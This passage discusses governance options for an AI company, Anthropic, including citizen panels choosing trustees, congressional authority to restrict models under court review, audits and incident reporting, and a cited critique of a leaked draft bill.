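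In Denmark, the Royal Danish Academy elects the Carlsberg Foundation's board, and employees elect four of Novo Nordisk's directors. Anthropic could let an outside body, perhaps a panel of randomly selected citizens, choose one or two of its trustees. These trustees would be a minority, and no panel could represent every country. But they could ask for the reasons behind decisions and tell the public if the answers were poor.

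Binding rules would add the most legitimacy, because a legislature has legal authority and a mandate from voters. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the government restrict a model temporarily, but only if the government discloses the restriction and courts can review it. Congress might also be able to overturn the restriction. According to Tech Policy Press, one bill would require independent audits and security tests, and another would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents.

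Much depends on who writes the rules. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers Anthropic's leaked draft bill stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He doubts it would be better than no new law, because it would override so many state laws.

Under a good law, directors would have to show that a model met a public standard, much as Novo Nordisk does with a new drug. They would not have to claim that they were deciding for humanity, and they could still hold back a model that met the standard.
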